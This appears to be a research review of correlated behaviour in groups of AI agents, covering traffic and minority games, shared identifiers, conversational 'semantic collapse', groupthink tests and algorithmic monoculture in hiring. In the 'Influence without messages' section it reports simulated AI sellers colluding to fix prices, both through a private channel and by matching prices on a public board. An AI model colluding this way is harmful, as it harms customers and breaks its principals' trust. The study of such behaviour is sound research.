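Without a broadcast, almost all the agents moved together. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other. All 29 left their road, which was slower, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the next split was 2 to 48. From then on, nearly everyone switched roads every morning. The agents could tell from their own travel times how crowded the roads were, so feedback could synchronise them even without a public report.

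The tip alone worked well because the agents split almost evenly over whether to follow it. Adding the one-sentence warning made almost all of them avoid the emptier road, apparently because they expected others to rush there. The rush didn't happen, so the road stayed nearly empty and the next morning's broadcast recommended it again, with the same warning. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road took about 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by being the only one to switch. The agents stayed on the crowded road even in runs extended to 100 days.

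The agents were responding to the information they received, not just following a habit. When the researchers replaced the travel times with the tip and warning halfway through a run, no agent chose the emptier road the next morning. When they made the opposite change, at least 96% of agents chose the emptier road, which at first only moved the traffic jam there.

Warning some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20 where the rest saw yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with fifteen warned and 95 with everyone warned. The travel times sent about 70% of agents to the emptier road, which was too many, while the warning sent only 4%. If 30% of agents get the warning, the expected share is

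$$0.7 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.04 \approx 0.50$$

The actual groups fluctuated more than this calculation implies, but the calculation explains why warning a minority helped. Different messages made copies of one model behave differently enough to use both roads.

The warning had a weaker effect on other models because they already tended to avoid the emptier road when they saw only the tip. It added about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models also never settled permanently on one road.

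Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.4 mini, whose average trip under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, kept choosing one road even without the warning, and its trips averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone. Its explanations mentioned other drivers' reactions more often than GPT-5.4 mini's did.

Thinking about what others will do can also help. *DPBench* (2026) tested five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a puzzle in which diners around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. If everyone grabs one fork at the same moment, nobody can get a second. The copies got stuck this way in 90% of runs with the default prompt, but in only 5% when the prompt asked them to reason about what the others would do. In the two-road game, by contrast, each agent expected the others to switch and didn't seem to consider that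 they might be reasoning the same way.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20. Trips averaged 62.0 minutes in the six groups that saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 minutes in the six that saw the tip and warning. Both averages are almost exactly what a group of 20 would get by tossing coins. GPT-5.4 mini groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

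Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and these habits were fairly stable over the game. Overall, people followed the tip in about half of their choices, with or without the warning. In contrast, 98 out of 100 agents that received the warning followed the tip less than 10% of the time. People's varied habits probably kept the roads balanced, although the experiment did not test this separately. People also earned more for shorter trips, while the agents had only their instructions.

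In a further 24 groups, people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone saw the tip and warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, they followed the tip 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents' trips take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, and the groups came close to this. The agents' similarity slowed their own trips more than the people's, but the group average doesn't show this. With ten agents, the average trip was only two minutes longer than the ideal, but the agents' trips took nine minutes longer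 than the people's.

### A shared number that means nothing

The two-road game mixes shared information with influence, because the agents' past choices affect what they read. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, removed this feedback. In groups of four isolated agents, each agent decided once whether to participate. The group's goal was for one third of its members to participate, and its loss was $(f-\tfrac{1}{3})^2$, where $f$ is the share that did. The prompts included an identifier unrelated to the task, a long random code like those software uses to label records.

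GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash used the identifier anyway. Their choices largely followed the rule of reading it as a number, scaling it to between 0 and 1, and participating if the result was below one third. This can work like a private lottery. When each agent had its own random identifier, the groups did at least as well as agents participating independently with probability one third.

When all four agents had the same identifier, the rule gave them all the same answer. GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous 91% of the time and Gemini groups 88%, compared with about 20% expected if the agents had chosen independently. The average participation rate hardly changed, so testing agents individually would not have revealed the problem. But the groups' average loss rose to about 0.2, compared with 0.056 for independent choices and 0.111 if nobody had participated.

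Identical prompts alone do not explain this result. Without any identifier, GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from how often its agents participated. GPT-6 Luna followed the identifier less consistently than GPT-6 Sol, and only 33% of its groups with a shared identifier were unanimous.

Even different identifiers can cause trouble if the part that matters is similar. One common type begins with its creation time. Four such identifiers created in the same millisecond differ in their later digits but are nearly equal as numbers, and at present they all fall far below one third. With these identifiers, over 90% of agents participated.

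Telling each agent to choose at random and independently of the others reduced agreement, but GPT-6 Sol groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time, and Gemini groups 69%. Mixing the two companies' models might not help either. The researchers did not test mixed groups, but GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice over 90% of the time when they saw the same identifiers.

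### Why the two causes multiply

These experiments suggest that the effects of shared information and shared training don't simply add up. In a simple model, two agents each choose between two options. They receive the same signal with probability $s$ and have the same rule for reading it with probability $u$. Each agent follows its rule with probability $q$ and otherwise chooses the other option. If the signals or the rules differ, the rules' recommendations are unrelated.

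Code the two options as $+1$ and $-1$. When both the signal and the rule match, the rules recommend the same option. Each agent's average choice is then $2q-1$ times that option, and the product of their choices averages $(2q-1)^2$. In all other cases it averages zero. If each rule recommends both options equally often over all signals, the correlation is therefore

$$r = s\,u\,(2q-1)^2$$

If $q = 0.9$ and all agents share both signal and rule, the correlation is 0.64, and 100 agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. If half the pairs share a signal and, separately, half share a rule, the correlation falls to 0.16, and the 100 agents are equivalent to about six independent ones. The correlation is zero if either $s$ or $u$ is zero.

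The experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Copies of GPT-6 Sol that shared a rule but had private identifiers instead of a common signal chose almost independently. People who read the same traffic warning but followed different rules stayed balanced. In both experiments, agents with the same rule and the same signal acted together.

The consistency of the response, $q$, also matters. Among agents that saw only the tip, 54% followed it, so two chosen at random would agree about half the time. With the warning, 96% avoided the emptier road, so two would agree about 92% of the time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated market, where false commentary that reached every AI trader made their errors fully correlated.

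The formula leaves out fixed preferences. Agents that favour the same option whatever they read will agree without a common signal, as isolated agents did when they named cities and colours. The formula also doesn't cover cases where different signals happen to produce the same answer, as with the time-stamped identifiers.

Whether a signal synchronises agents can also depend on how the software presents it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle. Each read a description of the others' positions and moved forwards, moved back or stayed put, with no instruction to line up. GPT-5.4 mini agents lined up in all 12 runs when they read a six-number summary, but in none when they read a histogram of how many agents were in each part of the circle. When each move covered a larger distance, Claude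 agents lined up in every run with the histogram and in none with the summary.

The summary leaves out some detail, so the wording was not the only difference. But GPT-5.4 mini responded differently to two histograms that showed the same figures under different labels. A report that synchronises one company's agents may therefore leave another company's agents spread out, and testing only one model would not show which company's agents would synchronise.

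### When too many competitors have the best model

If similar agents interfere with one another, a better model may lose its value as more competitors adopt it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) works out when this happens in the minority game. Copies of a model often do badly when they must make different choices in a single round, as Sinishaw and colleagues found for several small models. In a repeated game, the copies could use the history to vary their choices, so it was not obvious that they would fail there too.

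Suppose a share $f$ of the players uses a strong model and the rest use a weaker one. After a given history, the weaker agents lean slightly towards side A, choosing it with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+e$. The strong agents expect this and choose side B with probability $q$. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Count a choice of A as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$. A weaker agent's average choice is $(\tfrac{1}{2}+e)-(\tfrac{1}{2}-e) = 2e$, and a strong agent's is $(1-q)-q = -(2q-1)$.
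2. Averaged over the whole population, the vote is $2e(1-f) - (2q-1)f$. If this is positive, A is crowded and B wins. If it is negative, the strong agents have crowded B themselves and A wins.
3. The two pulls balance when $2e(1-f) = (2q-1)f$, which gives

$$f^* = \frac{2e}{2e+2q-1}$$

For $e = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$, the threshold is $0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 0.25$. In a large population, if 10% of players have the strong model, its users win 80% of the time and the others 40%. If 40% have it, its users win only 20% of the time and the others 60%. The strong model chooses B as reliably as before, but B is now the crowded side.

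The threshold is lower when the model is more reliable. Raising $q$ to 0.9 lowers it to 0.2, because fewer strong agents are then enough to fill the winning side.

The loss is avoidable, because the formula assumes that all the strong agents keep following the same rule. If they could divide between the two sides, they would keep an advantage of $2e/f$ points per round beyond the threshold, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. At a share of 40%, that is half a point. Chong and colleagues call the first case herding and the second sharing, and ran a pilot to see which one real models resemble. Eleven agents played 100 rounds, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All saw the last three winning sides, and the researchers analysed the final 50 rounds.

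| Strong agents out of 11 | Measured advantage | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results are much closer to herding. The researchers estimated $e$ as 0.039 and $q$ as 0.737, which gives a threshold of 0.14. The measured advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13. The strong agents' choices had correlations of 0.22 to 0.25, close to the predicted $(2q-1)^2 = 0.22$. When all 11 agents used the strong model, they lost 0.40 points per round on average, whereas 11 agents choosing by coin toss would lose about 0.25.

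The pilot is too small to be conclusive. It used one pair of models and one prompt, with two or three runs per row, and the predicted threshold could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. The advantage of a single strong agent is also uncertain, since its standard error is larger than the advantage. Any six agents that shared a rule, even one unrelated to the others' behaviour, would lose about as much (−0.28) as the six strong agents did, because six out of eleven are a majority whichever side they choose. The strong agents' loss therefore does not show that they had learned to predict the weaker ones.

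Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use or ignore. In theory, this could turn herding into sharing, but the strong agents would have to randomise more as their share grew. With $e = 0.1$, $q = 0.8$ and half the players using the strong model, they would need to toss a coin for just over two thirds of their choices. In the pilot, the correlation among six strong agents fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still lost to the weaker ones in the single run. The obvious rule was to choose A when the number was below one half, and the strong agents' choices matched it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the participation task, agents with a private random number used it every time, and the target of one third gave them an obvious cut-off.

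## Separating the effect of communication from that of shared training

Agents that agree after a discussion might have agreed without it. To measure what the discussion did, an experimenter needs to know how often the same agents agree when they work apart. The obvious experiment varies two things, whether the agents use the same model and whether they can communicate, and gives every agent the same task and the same facts. It produces four agreement rates:

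| | Isolated | Communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | $A_{s0}$ | $A_{s1}$ |
| Different models | $A_{d0}$ | $A_{d1}$ |

The effect of communication is the rise in agreement above the isolated baseline in the same row, which is $A_{s1}-A_{s0}$ for copies and $A_{d1}-A_{d0}$ for different models. Using a single model adds $A_{s0}-A_{d0}$, the difference between the two isolated rates.

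Different models share much of their training, so the second row isn't a baseline of independent choosers, and it helps to add a third row for people. Ballestero and colleagues' naming experiment provides the figures for the isolated column in all three rows. When nothing depended on matching, copies of one model agreed 58% of the time, different models 36% and people 14%. The gap between copies and different models was 22 percentage points, as was the gap between different models and people.

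That experiment had no communicating condition, so the one described here is hypothetical. Suppose discussion brings people and copies to the same final agreement rate of 0.70.

| | Alone | After discussion (invented) | Communication's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Copies of one model | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

Discussion produced most of the agreement among the people but little of it among the copies, although the two groups would look equally uniform to anyone who saw only the discussions. Undoing the discussion completely would return agreement to 0.14 among the people but only to 0.58 among the copies.

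The copies had less room to rise, so the small contribution from discussion doesn't prove that they resist influence. Discussion closed 65% of the gap between the people's starting rate and full agreement (0.56 out of 0.86), and 29% of the copies' gap (0.12 out of 0.42).

How much agreement comes from communication rather than shared training also depends on the task. In the letter-naming games, isolated copies with no history could match only about 10% of the time, while interacting populations often settled on a single letter, so nearly all of the agreement came from communication. With cities and flowers, most of the agreement was present before the agents could communicate.

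Communicating agents also get more text to read and more turns to revise their answers, and either could change what they say. A careful experiment controls for this by giving the isolated agents unrelated text and the same number of turns.

### Long conversations without a topic

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or reward. The copies spoke in random order, and another model decided who received each message. Each copy's prompt contained recent messages along with older ones retrieved from a memory store. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

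They cut each conversation into blocks of ten rounds, turned each block into an embedding and calculated two main measures:

- Within-run diversity is the distance between a block and the first block of the same conversation.
- Cross-run diversity is the average distance between blocks at the same point in separate conversations.

They also counted the distinct words used so far and calculated a Vendi score for short passages to see how varied the text was at each stage.

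The agents kept using new words, but their subjects changed little. In the second half of the conversations, the average distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.19. Vendi scores, which measure diversity on a scale where 1 means all the passages are completely dissimilar, fell from 0.716 in the first third of the conversations to 0.696 in the last. In a separate analysis, which inferred topics from words that occurred together, the drop was larger, from the equivalent of 2.4 topics per block to 1.6.

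Kong and colleagues call this "semantic collapse", a strong name for a 3% fall in the Vendi score. Their within-run measure also can't show a collapse by itself. It starts at zero, rises as the conversation moves away from its opening, and then levels off. A low plateau shows that the conversation stayed near its starting point, but it doesn't show that the agents came to agree with one another or that their range of ideas shrank. The topic analysis is better evidence that the range shrank.

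### The comparison with people

To compare the models with people, the researchers took six questions from Reddit and had groups of three copies of a model discuss them at the same length as the human discussions. The human discussions moved further from their openings (0.51 against 0.37) and had much higher Vendi scores (0.56 against 0.25). They also became slightly more varied over time, while the models' became slightly less varied.

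The human discussions had more participants than the agent discussions, which accounts for some of the difference. After a statistical adjustment for this, the gap in distance shrank from 0.14 to 0.13 and the gap in Vendi scores from 0.31 to 0.23. But the comparison is still between many different people and copies of one model, so it can't separate the agents' influence on one another from how similar they already were.

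In a larger comparison, the second comment in 2,000 Reddit threads was on average 0.69 away from the first, whereas the second message in the agents' conversations was only 0.28 away. By the 92nd message, the distances were 0.75 for Reddit and 0.46 for the agents. The gap between people and models was wider at the second message (0.41) than at the 92nd (0.29), so long interaction can't have created it. Similar training could explain it, but so could the way people use Reddit, where the second commenter often answers the original question and ignores the first comment.

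### Thirteen attempts to restore diversity

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds, but none reliably produced a broader conversation that still made sense. Six changed the settings or the prompt: adjusting the temperature, adjusting the maximum length of replies, choosing words in a way that avoids recent content, removing the long-term memory, retrieving more varied memories, and giving new instructions or personas. The other seven were mixing models, using "uncensored" versions, suppressing the models' tendency to agree, training a model to be diverse, varying the number of agents, switching to other software for running the agents, and inserting unrelated passages every 30 rounds.

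Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the number of different words by about 36 for Phi-4 and 21 for GPT-4-mini, but both measures of semantic diversity fell close to zero. An embedding model probably places random strings of words close together, even when the strings are all different, because none of them means much.

Training a small model with rewards for moving away from earlier text had the opposite result. Separate conversations differed more from each other, but only because each broke down into its own kind of nonsense. The inserted passages changed the subject briefly before the conversation drifted back.

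The most relevant test for groupthink concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. The test changed the internal activity of a Llama model to cut its bias towards agreeing by 58%. The model's conversations still narrowed, even though it had become so unlikely to agree that it would not give a plain yes to 2 + 2 = 4.

The uncensored models narrowed too, which Kong and colleagues take as evidence that safety training is not the only cause. We can infer little from this about post-training in general, because adjusting those models to refuse fewer requests would not have removed a learned preference for typical text. Comparing base models with their assistant versions would be a better test.

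Mixing GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in one conversation comes closest to the "different models, communicating" cell of the two-by-two design. It produced no reliable improvement either, though the test covered one combination of models in three runs.

With only three runs per condition, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. One alternative open-ended prompt raised DeepSeek's within-run diversity by 0.08, a large change when typical distances are around 0.2, but the increase fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The study found no reliable benefit from the interventions, but this doesn't show that they don't work.

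### One agent talking to itself

Kong and colleagues also ran conversations with only one participant. They removed the references to other agents from its prompt but kept the same memory system and temperature. As in the groups, the text moved away from its starting point at first, and then the movement slowed. They conclude that interaction between models "may not be a necessary condition" for this pattern.

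A lone agent can't conform, defer to a leader or fear exclusion, but it does read its own earlier text. Kong and colleagues think this is why its output loses diversity. What the model has already written becomes part of the prompt for what it writes next, so common themes get repeated and rare ones drop out.

Induction heads are a possible mechanism in Llama 3 8B. These attention heads, components that pick out relevant earlier text, find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it. In 61% of the cases examined, the repeated continuation became the model's top prediction. This effect grew slightly stronger as the conversation went on. The finding comes from one small model, and nobody has shown that switching these heads off would keep a conversation varied.

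In the single-agent result, as in the three-agent one, a levelling curve is weak evidence of narrowing. The lone agent also used a much smaller vocabulary than the groups, so having partners affected at least the wording. And an agent rereading 200 rounds of its own text differs from an isolated agent answering a question once. The result shows that a model can fall into repetitive patterns without a partner, but not how often two fresh copies would fall into the same ones.

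Cross-run diversity comes closer to answering that, since separate conversations never exchange messages. It stayed low, so separate conversations between copies of one model remained fairly similar. But different models stayed recognisable. A classifier trained to tell five models apart assigned an average probability of 97% to the right model for GPT-5.6 Terra's text and 99% for Claude Sonnet 5's, compared with 20% for guessing. Copies of a model seem to share habits that distinguish them from other models.

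### Is the structure of the group the main cause?

Chen and colleagues had teams of agents write research proposals and concluded that diversity collapses mainly because of how agents interact. Kong and colleagues' result with a single agent seems to contradict this, but the two studies measured different things. A team can become unanimous while separate teams stay as varied as before. If each team settles at random on one of two options, members of the same team always agree, but members of different teams agree only half the time.

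Chen and colleagues' main scores measure variety across separate teams' finished proposals on an assigned topic, while Kong and colleagues' within-run scores measure how far a single aimless conversation moves. The two studies don't clearly conflict even where they overlap. Chen and colleagues found that the spread of ideas within a session increased from round to round while the discussion settled on a general direction. Kong and colleagues also saw movement early on, and their plateau appeared over hundreds of rounds, far longer than any of Chen and colleagues' discussions.

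Each study seems to answer part of the question. Chen and colleagues showed that teams built on the same model can be more or less diverse depending on how they are organised. Kong and colleagues showed that exploration slows similarly without any organisation. Neither study compared teams with the same number of isolated agents doing the same task, so we can't tell from them whether communication or shared training has the larger effect.

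### A controlled test of messages

*Boundary_Sync* (Liu, 2026) includes a matched condition without communication, which both studies lack. Five GPT-4o agents with different personas, such as an activist and a traditionalist, assessed gender stereotypes about occupations in general, rather than in a particular text. In each of ten rounds, every agent assigned probabilities to five categories, from "neutral" to "stereotype reinforcing". In the communicating condition, agents periodically received their own previous answer, the average of the others' answers, and an instruction about how much weight to give each, typically 60% to their own and 40% to the group's.

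The outcome was a ratio called the coupling amplification factor,

$$\text{CAF} = \frac{\overline{\text{JSD}}_{\text{condition}}}{\overline{\text{JSD}}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The factor was 0.803 with communication and 0.978 without it, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Replacing the group's average with unrelated text from Wikipedia gave 1.082, so extra reading alone did not produce the effect.

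The JSD here compares each agent's new answer with its own previous one (after any blending with the group's), not with other agents' answers, so it doesn't cleanly measure communication's contribution. Five agents that held five different opinions and never changed them would score zero, the strongest "homogenisation" possible. The messages also reminded agents of their own previous answers, which could have made them more consistent without any social influence. Liu acknowledges this and treats the result as an upper limit. More direct evidence comes from a subset of ten runs, where different agents' answers were nearly identical with communication and less similar without it. Even there, the agents may have just followed an instruction to move towards the average.

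Agents' answers became steadier when the prompt included the group's average and returned to normal as soon as it was removed. The effect did not build up over time. When the average appeared in every round, the change from one answer to the next shrank almost to nothing within ten rounds.

### Agents on a shared forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger groups doing more realistic work. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They all had the same prompt and could post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. Anthropic compared them with agents that worked in parallel without contact, each assigned to a particular part of the code.

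With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws and the parallel agents found 21. Most of this difference came from how much text the groups processed and where they searched, rather than from communication. The forum group processed about four times as much text (27 million word fragments against 6.5 million), and roughly half of its findings came from places where the parallel agents had not been told to look. In the areas both groups searched, Anthropic judged them to be about equally efficient at finding flaws.

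Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. That overstates the parallel agents' contribution. The forum group also found more than half of their 21 flaws, so the parallel agents added only nine to a list of 266. The experiment does show that copies with the same prompt can work in different ways when they have a forum, since they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

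In other experiments, agents crowded together even though they could communicate:

- When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- When asked to make something impressive, over half of a group built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

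The branch name alone implies an agreement rate of at least 35%, since two agents drawn at random would both be among the 18 who chose it with probability $(18 \times 17)/(30 \times 29)$. The agents started at the same time, so they had probably read little from one another when they chose the name. Shared training and a shared prompt are the likely causes. In the third case, the agents could talk to one another but still clustered, and those with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

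Anthropic gives no comparable figures for people or for different models, so these are anecdotes. It also expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and won't all be versions of Claude.

### Groups with scattered evidence

Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a hidden-profile task with two options, in which the right choice depended on facts that were each known to only one agent. The agents discussed the task and then voted.

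| | Share of groups choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | nearly 100% |
| Groups using Mythos 5 | about 85% |
| Groups using the other models | 17% to 36% |

Each model played 400 times. Most groups succeeded less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Stasser and Titus's students similarly did worse than they would have with all the facts. Copies of one model can evidently hold different views when they have different information, and then fail to combine that information. Mythos 5's score suggests that this failure is not permanent, although even its groups did somewhat worse when they had to talk.

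*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three places where a group of LLM agents can go wrong: sufficiency, selection and utilisation. Sufficiency fails when the message format leaves out information that the decision requires, as when agents exchange only their votes. Selection fails when an agent doesn't realise which of its facts matter. Utilisation fails when the other agents receive the decisive fact but give it too little weight. Only a utilisation failure resembles people clinging to a consensus, and a group's final score can't show which failure occurred.

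### Influence without messages

Cutting off direct messages doesn't always isolate agents. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market, where they all paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model of such a market, customers buy from the cheapest seller and competition pushes the price down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

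When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still colluded, using a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. The board showed each agent's choices to all the others, so it was still a form of communication. To measure the board's effect, researchers would need another condition in which agents set prices without seeing it.

Less informative feedback can also link agents' behaviour. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) put GPT-4.1 agents in groups of ten. Each agent named a whole number, and the group tried to make its numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know one another's guesses or the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

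Agents that think alike can't always solve this. If ten agents name the same number every time, the total is always a multiple of ten, so with a target of 303 they would keep alternating between 300 and 310. To succeed, they have to name different numbers even though they have all received the same feedback. For example, three could say 31 while the other seven say 30.

Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave every agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Personas made the differences between agents more stable, and the added instruction strengthened this effect. Only the third prompt linked the agents' guesses in a way that helped predict the group's next error.

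However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. An analysis of whether the last prompt helped indirectly gave a borderline result ($p = 0.053$). The experiment shows that agents can take on different roles through feedback alone, but not that these roles made the groups much better at the task.

### When communication makes agents differ

The contribution of communication can be negative. In the naming experiment, isolated copies that were trying to give different answers still agreed 27% of the time. If the second copy could read the first one's answer, it could name something else, so agreement would fall to zero and communication's contribution would be −0.27. A message breaks the symmetry between the copies. Without one, they have to break it by choosing at random.

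The same applies to a search. If two copies try 100 possible passwords in the same order, together they cover no more than one would. If one announces that it will start from the end of the list, they cover twice as many until they meet in the middle.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, worked out when sharing results helps with harder searches. Suppose each wrong idea leads to $b$ new wrong ideas every round, and each result from a colleague has a probability $q$ of ruling out any given one. An agent that hears from $d$ colleagues, each reporting one result per round, multiplies its stock of wrong ideas by about

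$$b\,(1-q)^d$$

The search converges on the answer when this is below 1. If $b = 2$ and $q = 0.1$, six colleagues give 1.06 and seven give 0.96, so at least seven are needed. The value of $q$ is highest in problems where one result can rule out many combinations at once, as when engineers learn that a fault doesn't involve a particular setting. It is lower for password guessing, because a wrong guess doesn't help in choosing the next one.

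Simple rule-following programs matched these predictions closely, but AI agents matched them only partly. Some didn't share their results, some chose the tests that looked best for themselves, and some herded. The formula assumes that agents choose their tests independently, but if all the colleagues run the same test, seven reports contain no more information than one.

Better models may cooperate more readily. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions to predict. Each copy could test only eight inputs per function. Some groups had a message board, which their prompt mentioned but did not tell them to use. If the copies tested different inputs and pooled the results, each would have 40 data points per function instead of eight.

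Three of the 13 models gained substantially from the board. Google's Argon 4 improved most, from an average score of 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. Most of the others gained little or nothing, and three Claude models never posted. Eichhorn and colleagues measured performance, not diversity, so the gains don't prove that the copies divided up the inputs. But reading about a test it has already run doesn't help a copy, so the copies that gained must have had different information to share.

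### How well groupthink fits

Research on human groups, including Janis's work on groupthink, makes several predictions that can be checked against AI agents.

| Prediction | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Discussion makes different views more alike | Often, if the agents' views differ to begin with |
| Groups neglect facts that only one member knows | Yes for most models tested, much less for Mythos 5 |
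| A directive leader narrows the options | Perhaps, but the prompts told the other agents to follow the leader |
| One dissenter makes it easier for others to resist | Not reliably, and sometimes the reverse |
| Convergence depends on attachment to the group | No good evidence, and a lone agent can fall into a rut too |
| Separating the members restores diversity | Only the diversity that they had before they met |

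The first two predictions, which are about handling information, hold up best. An agent that continues the pattern in its prompt would behave as they predict, even without the motive Janis proposed, that members of a close-knit group seek agreement to protect their confidence. The predictions that depend on motives do worse, as they did in many of the tests on people.

Janis left some room for shared training by counting similar backgrounds and ideology among the conditions for groupthink. But in his theory, similarity contributes to a bad decision by making members more inclined to seek agreement. Similarity among copies of one AI model produces agreement directly, even if the copies have no information about each other.

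This is why the last prediction in the table matters most. Janis credited part of Kennedy's success in the missile crisis to splitting his advisers into subgroups, and the nominal groups in brainstorming research work on the same principle. Separation relies on members having different ideas that the group would otherwise suppress. It should also work for AI agents that start with different ideas. Populations of GPT-4o agents settled on one of two words even though the agents had no initial preference between them. Those agents would go back to choosing both words if researchers separated them and cleared their histories.

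Separating agents fails when they were alike from the start. In the invented example, it would lower the copies' agreement from 0.70 to 0.58, which is still four times the rate for isolated people. If the task rewards choosing differently, separation can even make results worse, because the copies can no longer use messages to divide the work.

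## What correlated agents do to markets, hiring and safety checks

Similar agents do the most harm where people count on them to make different mistakes. A rejected job applicant hopes that the next employer will judge afresh, and a company that has several agents check the same work hopes that one will catch what the others miss. It is uncertain how much harm similar agents already do. One study measured repeated rejection in hiring and another measured synchronised share trading, but neither proves that a shared model was the cause. The worst market failures have occurred only in simulations, and the danger to safety checks is mostly inferred from the errors that models share.

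### A better algorithm that leaves both employers worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shock. This differs from the common comparison to a field of identical crops, which does well until a disease arrives. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own assessor, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other firm's assessor, or use a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes.

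For example, in one of their models, with invented numbers, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies the ranking's probability by 0.5 for an assessor and by 0.46 for the algorithm. An assessor then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

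| | Rival uses an assessor | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an assessor | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets an average value of 6.18 instead of the 6.21 they would get with separate assessors, so the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 7.14 to 7.36 but lowers that of the second from 5.27 to 5.00. The second firm has to take the next name on the same list, which may rank someone wrongly, whereas a separate assessor might spot a strong candidate the first one missed.

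Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for assessors of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided that two conditions hold:

1. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice.
2. The firm that chooses second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

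Let $U_A$ and $U_H$ be the average value of the first hire with the algorithm and with an assessor. For the second hire, let $U_{AH}$ be the average value when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used an assessor, and define $U_{AA}$ and $U_{HH}$ in the same way. If the algorithm is no better than an assessor, condition 1 means that a firm facing a rival with the algorithm prefers its own assessor. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, it is indifferent:

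$$U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH}$$

The inequality is condition 2. Its left side is the total value of both hires when the firms share the algorithm, and its right side is the total when each uses its own assessor. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it but are still worse off than if each used its own assessor.

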